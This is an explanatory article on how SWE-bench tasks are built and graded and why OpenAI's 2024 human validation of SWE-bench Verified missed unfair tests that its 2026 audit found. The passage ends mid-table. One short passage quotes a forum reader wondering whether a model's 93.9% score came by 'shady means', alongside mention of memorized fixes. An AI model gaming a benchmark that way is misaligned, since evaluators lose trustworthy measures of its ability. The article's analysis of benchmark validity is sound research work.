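# Why SWE-bench Verified's 2024 human validation missed the task flaws OpenAI found in 2026

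## How a SWE-bench task is made and graded

SWE-bench is a collection of programming problems for measuring how well AI systems repair real software. Each problem comes from the public history of an open-source project, and a system solves it by changing the project's code so that a set of automatic tests passes. In August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of these problems, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), after software developers had screened a larger pool for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500, all of which one of its models often failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138. Most of the flaws were tests that reject correct solutions, which OpenAI had asked the developers to look for in 2024.

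### From pull request to task

The problems come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug in a project or wants a new feature opens an issue, a written report that others can comment on. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers discuss it, often ask for revisions, and merge it into the project once they are satisfied. A pull request usually includes tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result.

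In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories (a project's code together with its history), including the web framework Django, the algebra system SymPy and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue and it changed at least one test file. To find the issue, a script searched the title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". That left 11,407 candidates. The team then ran each candidate's tests on the code before and after the fix. They dropped candidates that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. The final set has 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

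A script also splits each pull request into two patches. Changes to files whose path contains a word like "test" or "testing" form the test patch, which is used to grade new solutions. The remaining changes form the gold patch, the original human-written fix.

Jimenez and colleagues saw that such tests could be unfair. A test may call a function that the gold patch creates, and a developer working from the issue alone is unlikely to guess the function's name. So they removed tasks whose tests raised an ImportError or AttributeError on the unfixed code, since these Python errors often indicate a missing name. Despite this filter, in 2026 OpenAI found a task whose tests import a new function that the description never mentions. The filter also misses tests that require a particular error message or return value, because they fail on the unfixed code without raising either error.

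Running the tests before and after applying the gold patch shows that they can distinguish the broken code from the patched code, but not whether a different correct fix would pass, because the procedure never runs one.

### What the model sees, and what counts as a pass

The model gets the issue text and a copy of the repository from just before the pull request. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the repository has 438,000 lines of non-test code. The model does not get the gold patch, the test patch or the pull request discussion. The dataset has a separate hints field with some comments written before the developer's first commit. Jimenez and colleagues did not use that field in their experiments. In OpenAI's 2024 description of the set-up, the model also works from the original issue text and the code.

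The model's answer is itself a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. To grade it, a program restores the repository to its earlier state, installs it, applies the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the test files that the pull request had changed. Two groups of tests in those files decide the result:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it. They check whether the model has solved the issue, and on the SWE-bench website the benchmark's creators call them "the primary signal for evaluation".
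- PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the gold patch. They catch a solution that breaks something else along the way.

The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, though one task has 1,633 FAIL_TO_PASS tests. A solution gets no credit unless every test in both groups passes, and a test that fails to run counts as a failure. One unreasonable line in one test can therefore make a correct solution fail.

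### Why a pull request's tests can be unfair

These tests are usually fine in their own projects, where the developer already had a fix and wanted to confirm that it worked, and perhaps to get a warning if somebody later undid it. Checking the exact wording of an error message does no harm there, but it becomes a problem when the same check is used to grade a stranger's solution. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, say the tests are unfair because developers wrote most of them to confirm one working fix, while the benchmark uses them as if every working fix would pass.

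OpenAI reached much the same view in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later benchmark built in a similar way. OpenAI added that issues and pull requests come out of people working together, often through long exchanges, so the description, code and tests do not necessarily form a self-contained exercise.

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) measured some of this drift by examining the issues, pull requests and discussions behind all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 12 tasks, the person who opened the issue added missing details later, in the discussion. In 6, the pull request addressed a new problem raised in the discussion. In 12, the pull request resolved several issues, but the task description covers only one. A model is given only the opening post, so it lacks information that a developer following the discussion at the time would have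 had.

When the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it gives models an instruction meant to prevent one such mismatch. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, a model without this instruction might restructure code in a conceptually correct way and still fail, for example because it renamed a method.

### A worked case: scikit-learn-14520

OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2024 with the task scikit-learn-14520. It concerns TfidfVectorizer, which turns a collection of documents into a table of weighted word counts. A user had noticed that the `copy` parameter of one of its methods has no effect, because the code uses `copy=False` whatever the caller passes in. The issue contains that observation, two links to lines of source code, and the closing question "Is there anything I am missing?"

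A developer with only this to go on would first have to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or something the maintainers intended. If it is a bug, the obvious fix is to make the parameter work by passing the user's value to the line that ignores it. Removing the parameter would also be defensible.

The maintainers chose to retire it gradually. The test from their pull request feeds sample text to the vectorizer, calls the method with `copy=True`, and passes only if the code issues a DeprecationWarning, Python's standard notice that a feature is due to be removed. The warning's text must also match, stating first that the "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then that backward compatibility will end in version 0.24.

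A developer who makes the parameter work fixes the user's complaint but still fails, because a working parameter triggers no warning. A developer who guesses that the maintainers wanted a deprecation and writes the right kind of warning also fails if the wording differs. Someone might work out the version numbers from the repository, but the sentence around them came from a discussion in the pull request, which the model cannot read. OpenAI judged the task "nearly impossible" for an AI system to solve under these conditions.

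The task still met the automatic criteria for inclusion. The call produces no warning on the unfixed code, so the test fails. The test passes with the gold patch and involves no newly invented function name. A person has to compare the issue with the test to catch the flaw, and OpenAI hired developers in 2024 to do this.

### Hidden requirements, narrow tests and wide tests

The deprecation message is a hidden requirement, which is anything the tests require that the issue neither states nor leaves as the only reasonable choice. The definition excludes requirements that are the only reasonable choice because no issue spells out everything, and a fair test may check what a careful reader would infer.

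Aggarwal and Hu consider a task's tests fair if they would pass every correct solution written by competent developers who work in the repository and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Contrived solutions do not count, and neither does one that fixes the reported example but leaves the same bug in closely related inputs. In one of their made-up cases, the issue describes a rounding function that turns 2.5 into 2.0 instead of 3.0. A test that also tries −2.5 is fair, even though negative numbers don't appear in the issue. In another, the requested behavior is "a clear error", and a test that accepts only one wording of it is unfair.

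This standard is strict. A task has a hidden requirement if its tests fail even one reasonable solution, even if most developers would happen to write one that passes. A task with a hidden requirement can therefore still be solved. When Aggarwal and Hu had two language models apply the standard, the models flagged four tasks that nearly all the leading AI systems solve. Those systems had mostly made the choice the tests require.

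In its 2026 audit, OpenAI classified most of the unfair tests it found as either narrow or wide. A narrow test requires one specific implementation detail, so it rejects other correct fixes. The scikit-learn test is narrow, and so is the test for django-16667. The django-16667 issue is a request to stop a date-picking form element from crashing when it receives an extremely large number. The test passes only if the repaired code returns the exact string "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't mention that value, and the code already had a different fallback for other malformed dates. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, examined the patches that fifteen AI systems had submitted for this task. None of the patches passed, although thirteen made the natural repair of extending the existing error handling to cover the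 new case.

A wide test checks functionality that the task description never asks for. The issue behind django-13794 asks that a template filter, a small text-processing tool for web pages, be able to join an ordinary string to a "lazy" one, which Django computes only when needed. But one of the tests adds two lazy integers, so a developer can fix the filter completely and still fail because the fix doesn't cover integers. Wide tests also arise when one pull request closes several issues. Wang and colleagues cite sphinx-10614, where the pull request closed three issues but the description contains only one, so a model can do everything it was told to do and still fail on the other two. In principle, this should be rare, because the script that Jimenez and colleagues wrote joins the texts of all the linked issues it finds.

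An unclear description is a different fault, and a reader can spot it without opening the tests. In sympy-20916, a user reported badly formatted output, but a maintainer had to ask for the code that produced it, and the reply contained key information that the task description lacks. The description in django-16667 is clear, and the fault is in the test. The scikit-learn task has both faults, since the issue doesn't make clear whether anything is broken and only one particular fix passes the test.

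It is not always clear whether a flaw lies in a task's description or in its tests. A hidden requirement is a mismatch between the two, and it can be fixed either by loosening the test or by adding the requirement to the description. In July 2026 OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts", so the second label now places the fault in the description. The distinction between description flaws and test flaws still matters for the 2024 screening, because reviewers rated the description and the tests separately, and a task with a perfectly clear description could fail only the rating for its tests.

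Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) found such tests in SWE-bench Verified. But the flaws that the 2024 reviewers missed and the 2026 audit found are mostly tests that reject correct fixes.

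## How the 2024 screening chose 500 tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its own safety testing. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company tracks whether its models are gaining dangerous abilities, partly by measuring how well they work on software without human help. Unsolvable tasks would make the models look weaker than they were. Besides the unfair tests and vague issue texts, OpenAI found that some software environments were so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the model wrote. To fix the environment problem, it worked with SWE-bench's creators to build a new grading program that runs the tasks in isolated containers. To check the tests and issue texts, it hired people to read the tasks.

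### The reviewers

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks themselves, carefully enough to be confident of the answers. They used these tasks in onboarding tests that every candidate had to pass, and gave detailed feedback along the way. The 93 developers who took part all had Python experience. They did not have to know Django, SymPy or the other projects beforehand, but OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase they worked on.

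OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI wrote in 2026 that they worked independently. That makes 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per developer. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the work took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review. That estimate is plausible because each task usually took 20 to 40 minutes when the paper's own team of seven researchers applied OpenAI's rating scheme to another set of tasks. Moving to an unfamiliar project often added up to two hours.

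Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who helped create SWE-bench Verified, defended the expense in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast. She said that three reviews were necessary because it is hard for a reviewer to understand the problem and the patch in the context of the whole codebase. She knew the results of the new audit by then, and added that "maybe we should have done more".

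### One reviewer's path through the form

Each reviewer worked through OpenAI's questionnaire, *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, to determine whether a task was usable. The questionnaire starts with two conditions for this. The issue text must make clear what a correct solution should look like, and the tests must check for that solution and nothing unrelated.

The reviewer began by opening the pull request and getting familiar with it and the relevant code, so the reviewer could see the maintainers' solution before the first question.

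Reviewers next rated the issue text from 0 to 3. OpenAI told them not to follow external links in it or read the discussion below it, since the model would see neither. (It later told them to assume that the model could see embedded images.) Reviewers had to imagine that they were experienced engineers with full access to the code, resolving the issue from this text alone without asking anyone for clarification. They explained the rating in at least 100 characters, pointing to particular files, functions or lines where relevant.

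The form then showed the gold patch and the test patch. The reviewer studied the tests, went back to the issue text if necessary, and rated how well the tests would treat other people's solutions. This rating also ran from 0 to 3 and needed a written explanation. OpenAI gave an example task for every rating on both scales:

| Rating | Issue text | Example | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
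| 0 | Clear about what a successful solution requires | pylint 5201 | Cover all possible solutions perfectly | sympy 13574 |
| 1 | Leaves some blanks, but has a sensible interpretation | sympy 18030 | Cover most correct solutions, but may miss some unusual ones | scikit-learn 12471 |
| 2 | Vague, so that it is unclear what would count as success | scikit-learn 14520 | Work, but may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions | sympy 17022 |
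| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | pylint 5743 | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue | scikit-learn 14520 |

The task with the deprecation message, scikit-learn-14520, appears twice, so every reviewer had an example, marked with the worst rating, of a test that requires unstated wording.

OpenAI also published a review of a task that passed easily. A SymPy user had reported that the function `kernS` crashes on (2*x)/(x-1), and the issue includes the code that triggers the crash. The test calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks the result. The reviewer gave both the issue text and the tests a 0, explaining that the test uses exactly the case in the issue and so will cover all possible solutions.

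After the two main ratings, the reviewer estimated how long the task would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase. The choices were under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. If the issue was too vague to solve, the reviewer was to assume that someone had told the engineer what the solution should do, but not how to implement it. The estimate therefore didn't reflect how clearly the issue was written, and even a hopelessly vague one could be rated "under 15 minutes".

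In the last two questions, reviewers said whether there was any other major reason not to use the task, such as tests so easy to game that a wrong solution would pass, and rated their confidence in all their answers from 1 to 5.

### The warning about hidden requirements

OpenAI explicitly told the reviewers to look for the flaw that it found again in 2026. The form's section on tests was headed "False Negatives", meaning correct solutions that the tests would reject. OpenAI reminded reviewers that the developers had written the tests with only the gold patch in mind, and said that the most common problems were "subtle discrepancies between the tests and the issue text". Its examples were tests that rely on a function, variable name or error message that the gold patch introduces but the issue text does not mention. It asked reviewers to check carefully for these and to remember that the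 engineer would see neither the pull request nor the tests.

That is a good description of what OpenAI called narrow tests two years later. The instructions also cover wide tests, though more briefly. A rating of 3 applies to tests that are too broad, and the form's introduction rules out tests of unrelated functionality. The reviewers therefore missed these flaws despite being told to look for them.

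The reviewers also found many unfair tests, often unanimously, even when the task description gave them no other reason for suspicion. One task in the 2024 pool, django-15869, asks for the `length_is` template filter to be deprecated, and the test requires the exact text of the deprecation warning. The reviewers rated these tests inadequate for that reason, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study from Zhejiang University. Aggarwal and Hu counted 112 tasks in which all three reviewers said that the tests might reject valid solutions but found the issue text clear and no other major problem. The two language models they used as judges agreed on 65 of the 67 such tasks held back for testing.

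The reviewers were not consistent about this, however. The Zhejiang researchers wanted reliable labels for training and testing an automatic reviewer, so they started with the tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted or all three had rejected. Two of the researchers then read these tasks themselves. They dropped 148 of 981 Python tasks from the set for judging tests, either because the reviewers had accepted a test that requires an exact error message missing from the issue, or because the two researchers could not agree with each other. This suggests that all three reviewers sometimes accepted a flaw that the instructions had warned them about.

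The number 148 probably overstates how often this happened, judging by the example in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. A Django user complained that some subcommands print a raw stack trace when given a bad argument, while other commands print a readable error. The test expects a line that ends with "argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'". *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* counts the reviewers' pass as a mistake because the issue text does not contain that line. But argparse, the standard Python library that Django's commands are built on, produces this wording by itself. A developer who restored the normal error formatting in the obvious way would pass the test without thinking about the message. The reviewers were arguably right to pass this task, and a count based on exact messages will include other cases like it.

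### One bad rating removed a task

Three people rated the issue text and the tests of every task. OpenAI took the highest (most severe) of the three ratings for each, and removed the task if either was 2 or 3. It also removed every task for which a reviewer had reported another major problem.

OpenAI's rule removed a task even if two reviewers gave its tests a 0 and only the third gave them a 2, though the average is below 1 and a majority vote would have kept the task. OpenAI said it was this strict because a reviewer can easily overlook a problem, and because it is sometimes debatable whether something is a problem at all. It accepted that the rule would remove some good tasks in return for more confidence in those that remained.

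A task could get into SWE-bench Verified only if all three reviewers rated its issue text 0 or 1, all three rated its tests 0 or 1, and none of them reported another major problem. The tests for the 500 selected tasks therefore received 1,500 ratings, all of them 0 or 1. None of the tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed in 2026 had been included over a reviewer's objection.

Oliva and colleagues, who worked with the ratings OpenAI released, describe the same threshold, with both ratings below 2. They also write that OpenAI used a moderator to resolve disagreements between reviewers. OpenAI doesn't mention a moderator in its own account, and its rule leaves little for one to do because it always uses the most severe rating. OpenAI says this method amounts to removing any task in which any one of the three reviewers found a problem.

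The published rule does not use the reviewers' confidence, so a score of 1 did not exclude a task, however unsure the reviewer was. The time estimates did not affect whether a task passed either, but OpenAI later used them to choose among the tasks that passed.

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI reports that the screening removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 1,160. The issue text had a severe rating in 38.3% of the tasks (about 651), and the tests had one in 61.1% (about 1,038). The total removed also includes tasks with other major problems.

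These percentages overlap. Since 68.3% of tasks failed and 61.1% had bad tests, only 7.2%, or about 122 tasks, failed for other reasons alone. Roughly nine in ten of the removed tasks therefore had a severe rating for their tests. Only 38.3% had a bad issue text, so at least 22.8%, or 387 tasks, had bad tests and an acceptable issue text. The tasks OpenAI found flawed in 2026 typically had this combination too, so the reviewers had caught hundreds of such tasks but missed the ones that stayed in.

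The remaining 31.7% comes to about 539 tasks, from which OpenAI chose 500. It first included all 45 tasks that the reviewers expected to take more than an hour, then filled the other 455 places at random from the roughly 494 shorter tasks that had passed. About 39 tasks that had satisfied all three reviewers were therefore left out by chance.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 |
| Drawn at random for review | 1,699 |
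| Removed by the reviewers' ratings | about 1,160 |
| Passed | about 539 |
| Kept as SWE-bench Verified | 500 |

The screening kept a much smaller share of long tasks than of short ones. OpenAI reports that 77.8% of the 1,699 original tasks would take less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer ones. The 500 tasks it kept are mostly small repairs. By Aggarwal and Hu's count, 194 are estimated at under 15 minutes, 261 at 15 minutes to an hour, and 45 at more than an hour, including only three above four hours. If these figures are right, about 12% of the longer tasks passed, compared with about 34% of the shorter ones. A plausible reason is that a bigger change involves more decisions, so there are more details that a test can check and an issue can leave out.

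### How good the result looked

In 2024 OpenAI called its screening process "likely to be overzealous", meaning that it probably removed too many tasks. OpenAI said this gave it high confidence that the remaining tasks were feasible.

The first scores seemed to support this. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, had solved 16% of the original SWE-bench with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. (A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it search a repository and edit files.) It solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Scores depend a good deal on the scaffold, though. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved only 23% of Verified with a different one.

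The new set contained a larger share of short tasks, which could by itself explain the higher scores, so OpenAI also compared scores within each band of estimated time, averaged over several scaffolds. If the screening had only replaced long tasks with short ones, the scores within each band should have stayed the same, as they roughly did for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier selection designed to be easier. With Verified, the scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two below an hour, which contain most of the tasks. The reviewers had estimated the time as if any confusion in the issue had been cleared up, so an impossible task could be in the easiest band, and removing it would raise the score there. The comparison therefore supports OpenAI's view that the screening removed many tasks that were close to impossible.

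The same two scores also allow a rough estimate of how GPT-4o did on the tasks that the reviewers removed. About 31.7% of the tasks passed the screening, and if GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, they contributed 10.5 of the 16 percentage points it scored on the original benchmark. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed tasks, which made up 68.3% of the total, so it solved about 8% of them. This assumes that the 500 tasks are typical of all those that passed and that the 1,699 are typical of SWE-bench. The gap between 8% and 33% is large, partly because the removed tasks were longer. GPT-4o could still solve some of the removed tasks, as one would expect if the screening was slightly too strict.

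Comparing average scores on the kept and removed tasks could not establish whether every kept task was fair. A few dozen impossible tasks among the 500 would hardly have reduced the improvement. GPT-4o was still failing two thirds of the benchmark in August 2024, so a failure caused by an unfair test looked like any other failure.

Outsiders largely trusted the result. In June 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, and gave the three independent reviews as the main reason the share was low. The top five submissions on the leaderboard had all failed 85 of the 500 tasks. Brand and Denain read 40 of these and judged 14 to be invalid. They applied that rate to all 85, which came to about 6% of the benchmark, and reached 10% by assuming that tasks solved by only one or two of the five submissions were faulty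 just as often. They meant 10% as an upper bound and had deliberately judged the tasks strictly. For example, they marked one task as invalid because its issue describes a problem with negative hours but its tests also check negative minutes, which many developers would consider fair.

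## What the 2026 audit examined and how many flawed tasks it found

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly. The best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether models failed the remaining tasks because they lacked the ability or because the tasks were flawed, so it had engineers re-examine 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

### How OpenAI chose and checked the 138 tasks

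OpenAI ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times and audited the tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. A model writes a different solution on each run, so one failure may be bad luck, but repeated failure on the same task means that either the model can't do it or the test is unfair.

The post does not say how many of the 64 runs had to fail for a task to count as not consistently solved. It also describes the 138 as tasks that "models often failed to solve", while on the Latent Space podcast Glaese spoke of problems that no model was solving, which is a stronger claim. A task that o3 solved in 40 of its 64 runs might count as not consistently solved, even though its tests clearly accept some solutions. So the 138 may range from tasks o3 never solved to tasks it solved in most runs.

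At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, for a total of at least 828 reviews and at least twice as many per task as in 2024. If an engineer reported a flaw, a second team checked it. This second check could catch false alarms but not flaws that every engineer had missed, which would tend to make the count too low. That may be why OpenAI says "at least 59.4%" in one place.

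The engineers may also have had more information than the 2024 reviewers. Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Evals team, told Latent Space she believed the engineers could look at the models' solutions. She also said that colleagues had done most of the analysis, so her account of the details is partly second-hand. Glaese called the work "a deeper dive" than the original screening.

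OpenAI seems to have judged at least some of the tasks before it released GPT-5.2. According to Watkins, when GPT-5.2 came out, her colleagues noticed it solving 31 problems from a set that should have been very hard to solve fairly. Judging the tasks that early would explain why an audit published in February 2026 used o3, an older model, to choose them.

### From percentages to tasks

OpenAI reported its results as percentages of the 138 tasks, and each percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks. The notes to the Latent Space interview confirm two of these counts, 49 tasks with narrow tests and 26 with wide tests.

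| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All flawed tasks | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |
| No serious flaw reported | 40.6% | 56 | 11.2% |

The first three rows add up to 82, so OpenAI put each flawed task in only one category. A task can have one test that requires a particular function name and another that checks an unrelated feature, but the published figures would count only one of these faults. More than 26 tasks could therefore have a wide test, and more than 49 could have a narrow one.

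In the post's opening summary, OpenAI says that 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject functionally correct solutions. Later in the post, it uses the same figure for a broader category, serious flaws "in test design and/or problem description". Both descriptions can be right only if all 82 tasks have a test that rejects correct solutions, including the seven that OpenAI could not classify as narrow or wide. OpenAI says nothing more about those seven, so the safer figure for unfair tests is 75 tasks, which is 54.3% of the audited set and 15% of the benchmark.

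Later papers repeat one account or the other. Aggarwal and Hu cite the audit for tests that reject correct submissions, and Gerek and colleagues cite it for flaws in tests or task descriptions. Only seven tasks are in doubt, so the totals hardly change. But if some of the seven are flawed only in their descriptions, the 2024 reviewers missed those flaws when rating the descriptions, not the tests.

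OpenAI also says the flaws make the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" for even the most capable model or human. That is too strong for at least some of them, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, though it may have relied partly on original fixes memorized from its training data. The Latent Space notes call more than 60% of the remaining problems "unsolvable", which rounds the share up and omits OpenAI's qualification that some may be only "extremely difficult".

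### What the audit implies about all 500 tasks

If OpenAI's verdicts are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. This is a minimum because the audit did not examine the other 362 tasks. A task whose tests demand an unstated detail would not have been among the 138 audited tasks if o3 usually happened to choose that detail.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. Gerek and colleagues warn against extending it to the whole benchmark, which would give 297 flawed tasks, because the audited tasks were chosen for being hard. Unfair tests make models fail, so the tasks that models fail will include a higher share of unfair tests than a random sample would.

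Other researchers have measured the size of this effect. Aggarwal and Hu, using language models as judges, classified the tests as unfair in 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, and in 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. Wang and colleagues found mismatches between issues and pull requests in 14 of the 34 tasks (41.2%) that none of 131 systems had solved, and in 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 systems had solved.

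These figures allow a rough estimate for the 362 unaudited tasks. If 5% of them are flawed, that adds about 18 to the 82, for a total of about 100, or 20% of the benchmark. The true number could well be higher, because the 5% comes only from tasks that nearly all the other submissions solve, and the unaudited tasks may include some that o3 consistently solves but many of those submissions fail. The estimate is close to the 23% of all 500 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged.

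In an April 2026 discussion of the audit on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader asked whether a quarter of the benchmark had been wrong all along, and others pointed out that the figure was nearer one in six. Another reader noted that an Anthropic model had by then scored 93.9%, so it seemed to have failed fewer tasks than were flawed. The reader asked whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative, or whether Anthropic had got its score "through some shady means".

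A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. This is true even if the tasks OpenAI audited were not representative of the benchmark. The model may have remembered the required details from training or guessed them from the project's conventions, and some of OpenAI's verdicts may be too harsh. The score alone does not show how much each contributed.

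For the same reason, the 83.6% of tasks left after subtracting the flawed ones is not a ceiling on the score. When asked on the Latent Space podcast what the ceiling might be, Watkins said it was hard to say. Given the 31 tasks GPT-5.2 had solved, she thought models might already have reached the highest score possible without contamination. According to the podcast's notes, SWE-bench's creators consider the benchmark used up at a score somewhere between 87% and 95%.

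### Why the flaws became prominent only later

A fixed number of flawed tasks makes up a growing share of a model's failures as the model improves. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks, which means it failed 334. The 82 flawed tasks could account for at most about a quarter of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and the same 82 could account for about 85% of them.

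| Score | Tasks failed | Flawed tasks as a share of failures, if the model fails all 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 334 | 25% |
| 74.9% (best score six months before the audit) | about 126 | 65% |
| 80.9% (best score at the time of the audit) | about 96 | 86% |

The first row is probably close to the truth, since GPT-4o was much weaker than o3, and even o3 could not reliably solve any of these tasks. The other two rows are upper limits because stronger models pass some of the flawed tasks. For example, if a model scores 80.9% and passes 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have done, the other 51 make up about 53% of its failures, which is still twice the share for GPT-4o.

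The flaws also became large compared with the differences between models. The six-month rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2 percentage points) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model could therefore improve its score by as much just by passing the unfair tests. A few points were not a concern in 2024, because the leading models were still far apart and far from the top.

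Better models also reduced the work of finding flaws. If OpenAI had assigned six engineers to every task that GPT-4o failed, it would have needed 2,004 reviews and found these flaws in about a quarter of the tasks. Using o3 instead, it needed 828 reviews and found them in well over half of the tasks reviewed.

This explains why OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in 2026 and why it found flawed tasks, but not why reviewers had passed those tasks in 2024. The reviewers read every task in their pool, regardless of how GPT-4o had done on it, rather than a list of failures in which a few dozen unfair tests could get lost among hundreds of hard but fair ones. A test that imports a function the issue never mentions was just as visible when models failed 334 tasks as when they failed 96.

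Progress could help explain why the 2024 validation missed the flaws. By 2026 the engineers could probably compare a test with a competent solution that had failed it, whereas the 2024 form showed reviewers only the maintainers' fix. This difference is in the material the reviewers had, and is unrelated to the falling number of failures.

### Other counts use other definitions

Brand and Denain made their estimate of 5% to 10% eight months before OpenAI published its audit. Much like OpenAI, they looked for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests. In one of their examples, the merged fix did not use the FutureWarning (a Python notice about coming changes) suggested in the issue. In another, a Django ticket refers to a test patch the model cannot see.

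A difference in coverage can't fully explain the gap between the two results. Brand and Denain rejected 14 of the 40 tasks they read, or 35%. At that rate, OpenAI's engineers would have found 48 flawed tasks among the 138, but they found 82. If anything, Brand and Denain's tasks should have contained more flaws, because five strong submissions had all failed them, while OpenAI's tasks only had to be ones o3 had trouble with. Brand and Denain also described their own standard as very strict.

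Forty tasks is a small sample, but if the true rate were around 59%, chance alone would rarely produce a result of 35%. The difference is more likely due to the number of reviewers. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, any of whom could report a flaw, and a flaw that two readers miss may be obvious to a third who knows the project better. OpenAI's engineers may also have been too ready to find fault.

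Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its benchmark page but still quotes Brand and Denain's estimate, which it published, that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. Ten percent is 50 tasks, and OpenAI judged 82 to be flawed. Even if all 362 unaudited tasks were fair, at least 32 of those 82 verdicts would have to be wrong for the estimate to hold.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some have tests that need network access, and others need software versions that are no longer compatible with each other. The estimates of unfair tests don't include these failures. The failures also depend on who runs the benchmark, and systems in another set of runs solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once.

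Wang and colleagues read all 500 tasks, so their figure needs no extrapolation. One member of the team sorted the tasks into categories, a second reviewed the categories and a third helped settle disagreements. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 tasks, or 13.6%. That looks close to OpenAI's 16.4%, but the two figures mostly count different things. Some tasks have more than one kind of mismatch, so the categories add up to more than 68:

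| Mismatch | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The pull request introduced new bugs or fixed the issue only partly | 30 |
| The pull request did more than the issue asked | 22 |
| The issue text was incomplete, or later discussion changed the request | 18 |
| The pull request repaired or completed an earlier one | 3 |
| The tests demand exact wording or values that the issue does not give | 1 |

The largest category has little to do with unfair tests. In sympy-13852, for example, the pull request fixed the reported problem but caused random test failures, so the developers had to repair it later. Wang and colleagues include such tasks because the tests may treat a bug as correct behaviour or check only part of a solution. Either can happen, but a later repair alone does not show that the tests would reject a good fix.

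The second category, with 22 tasks, resembles OpenAI's wide tests, with 26. The counts for narrow tests differ much more. OpenAI found 49, while Wang and colleagues put only one task, astropy-13033, in their category for unstated wording or values. In that task, a user asks for an error message that names the missing columns, and the test requires one particular sentence. The category leaves out django-16667, even though its test accepts only the string "0-0-0". A test that imports a function the issue never mentions doesn't clearly fit any of the five categories.

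The method probably accounts for much of this gap. Wang and colleagues start from what people wrote about the issue and the pull request, then use the code to confirm what the text suggests. This works well when a pull request says that it closes three issues. But a narrow test usually leaves no trace in the text, because the developers saw nothing wrong with it and so didn't discuss it.

They also count a description as incomplete only if a maintainer asked for missing information or the developers later agreed to change the request. They prefer this standard because it depends less on the researcher's opinion. But a longtime maintainer may understand a report that would leave an outsider guessing, and then the task counts as sound.

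Excluding the 30 defective pull requests and the 3 follow-up ones leaves at most 41 tasks whose mismatch resembles the flaws in OpenAI's audit. That is 8.2% of the benchmark, about half of OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%. The similarity between 13.6% and 16.4% is therefore mostly a coincidence, and the lower figure is only weak evidence against the higher one.

| Count | Tasks examined | What counted as a flaw | Flawed tasks | Share of all 500 |
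|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of 85 that the top five submissions failed | Unclear description or overly restrictive tests | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
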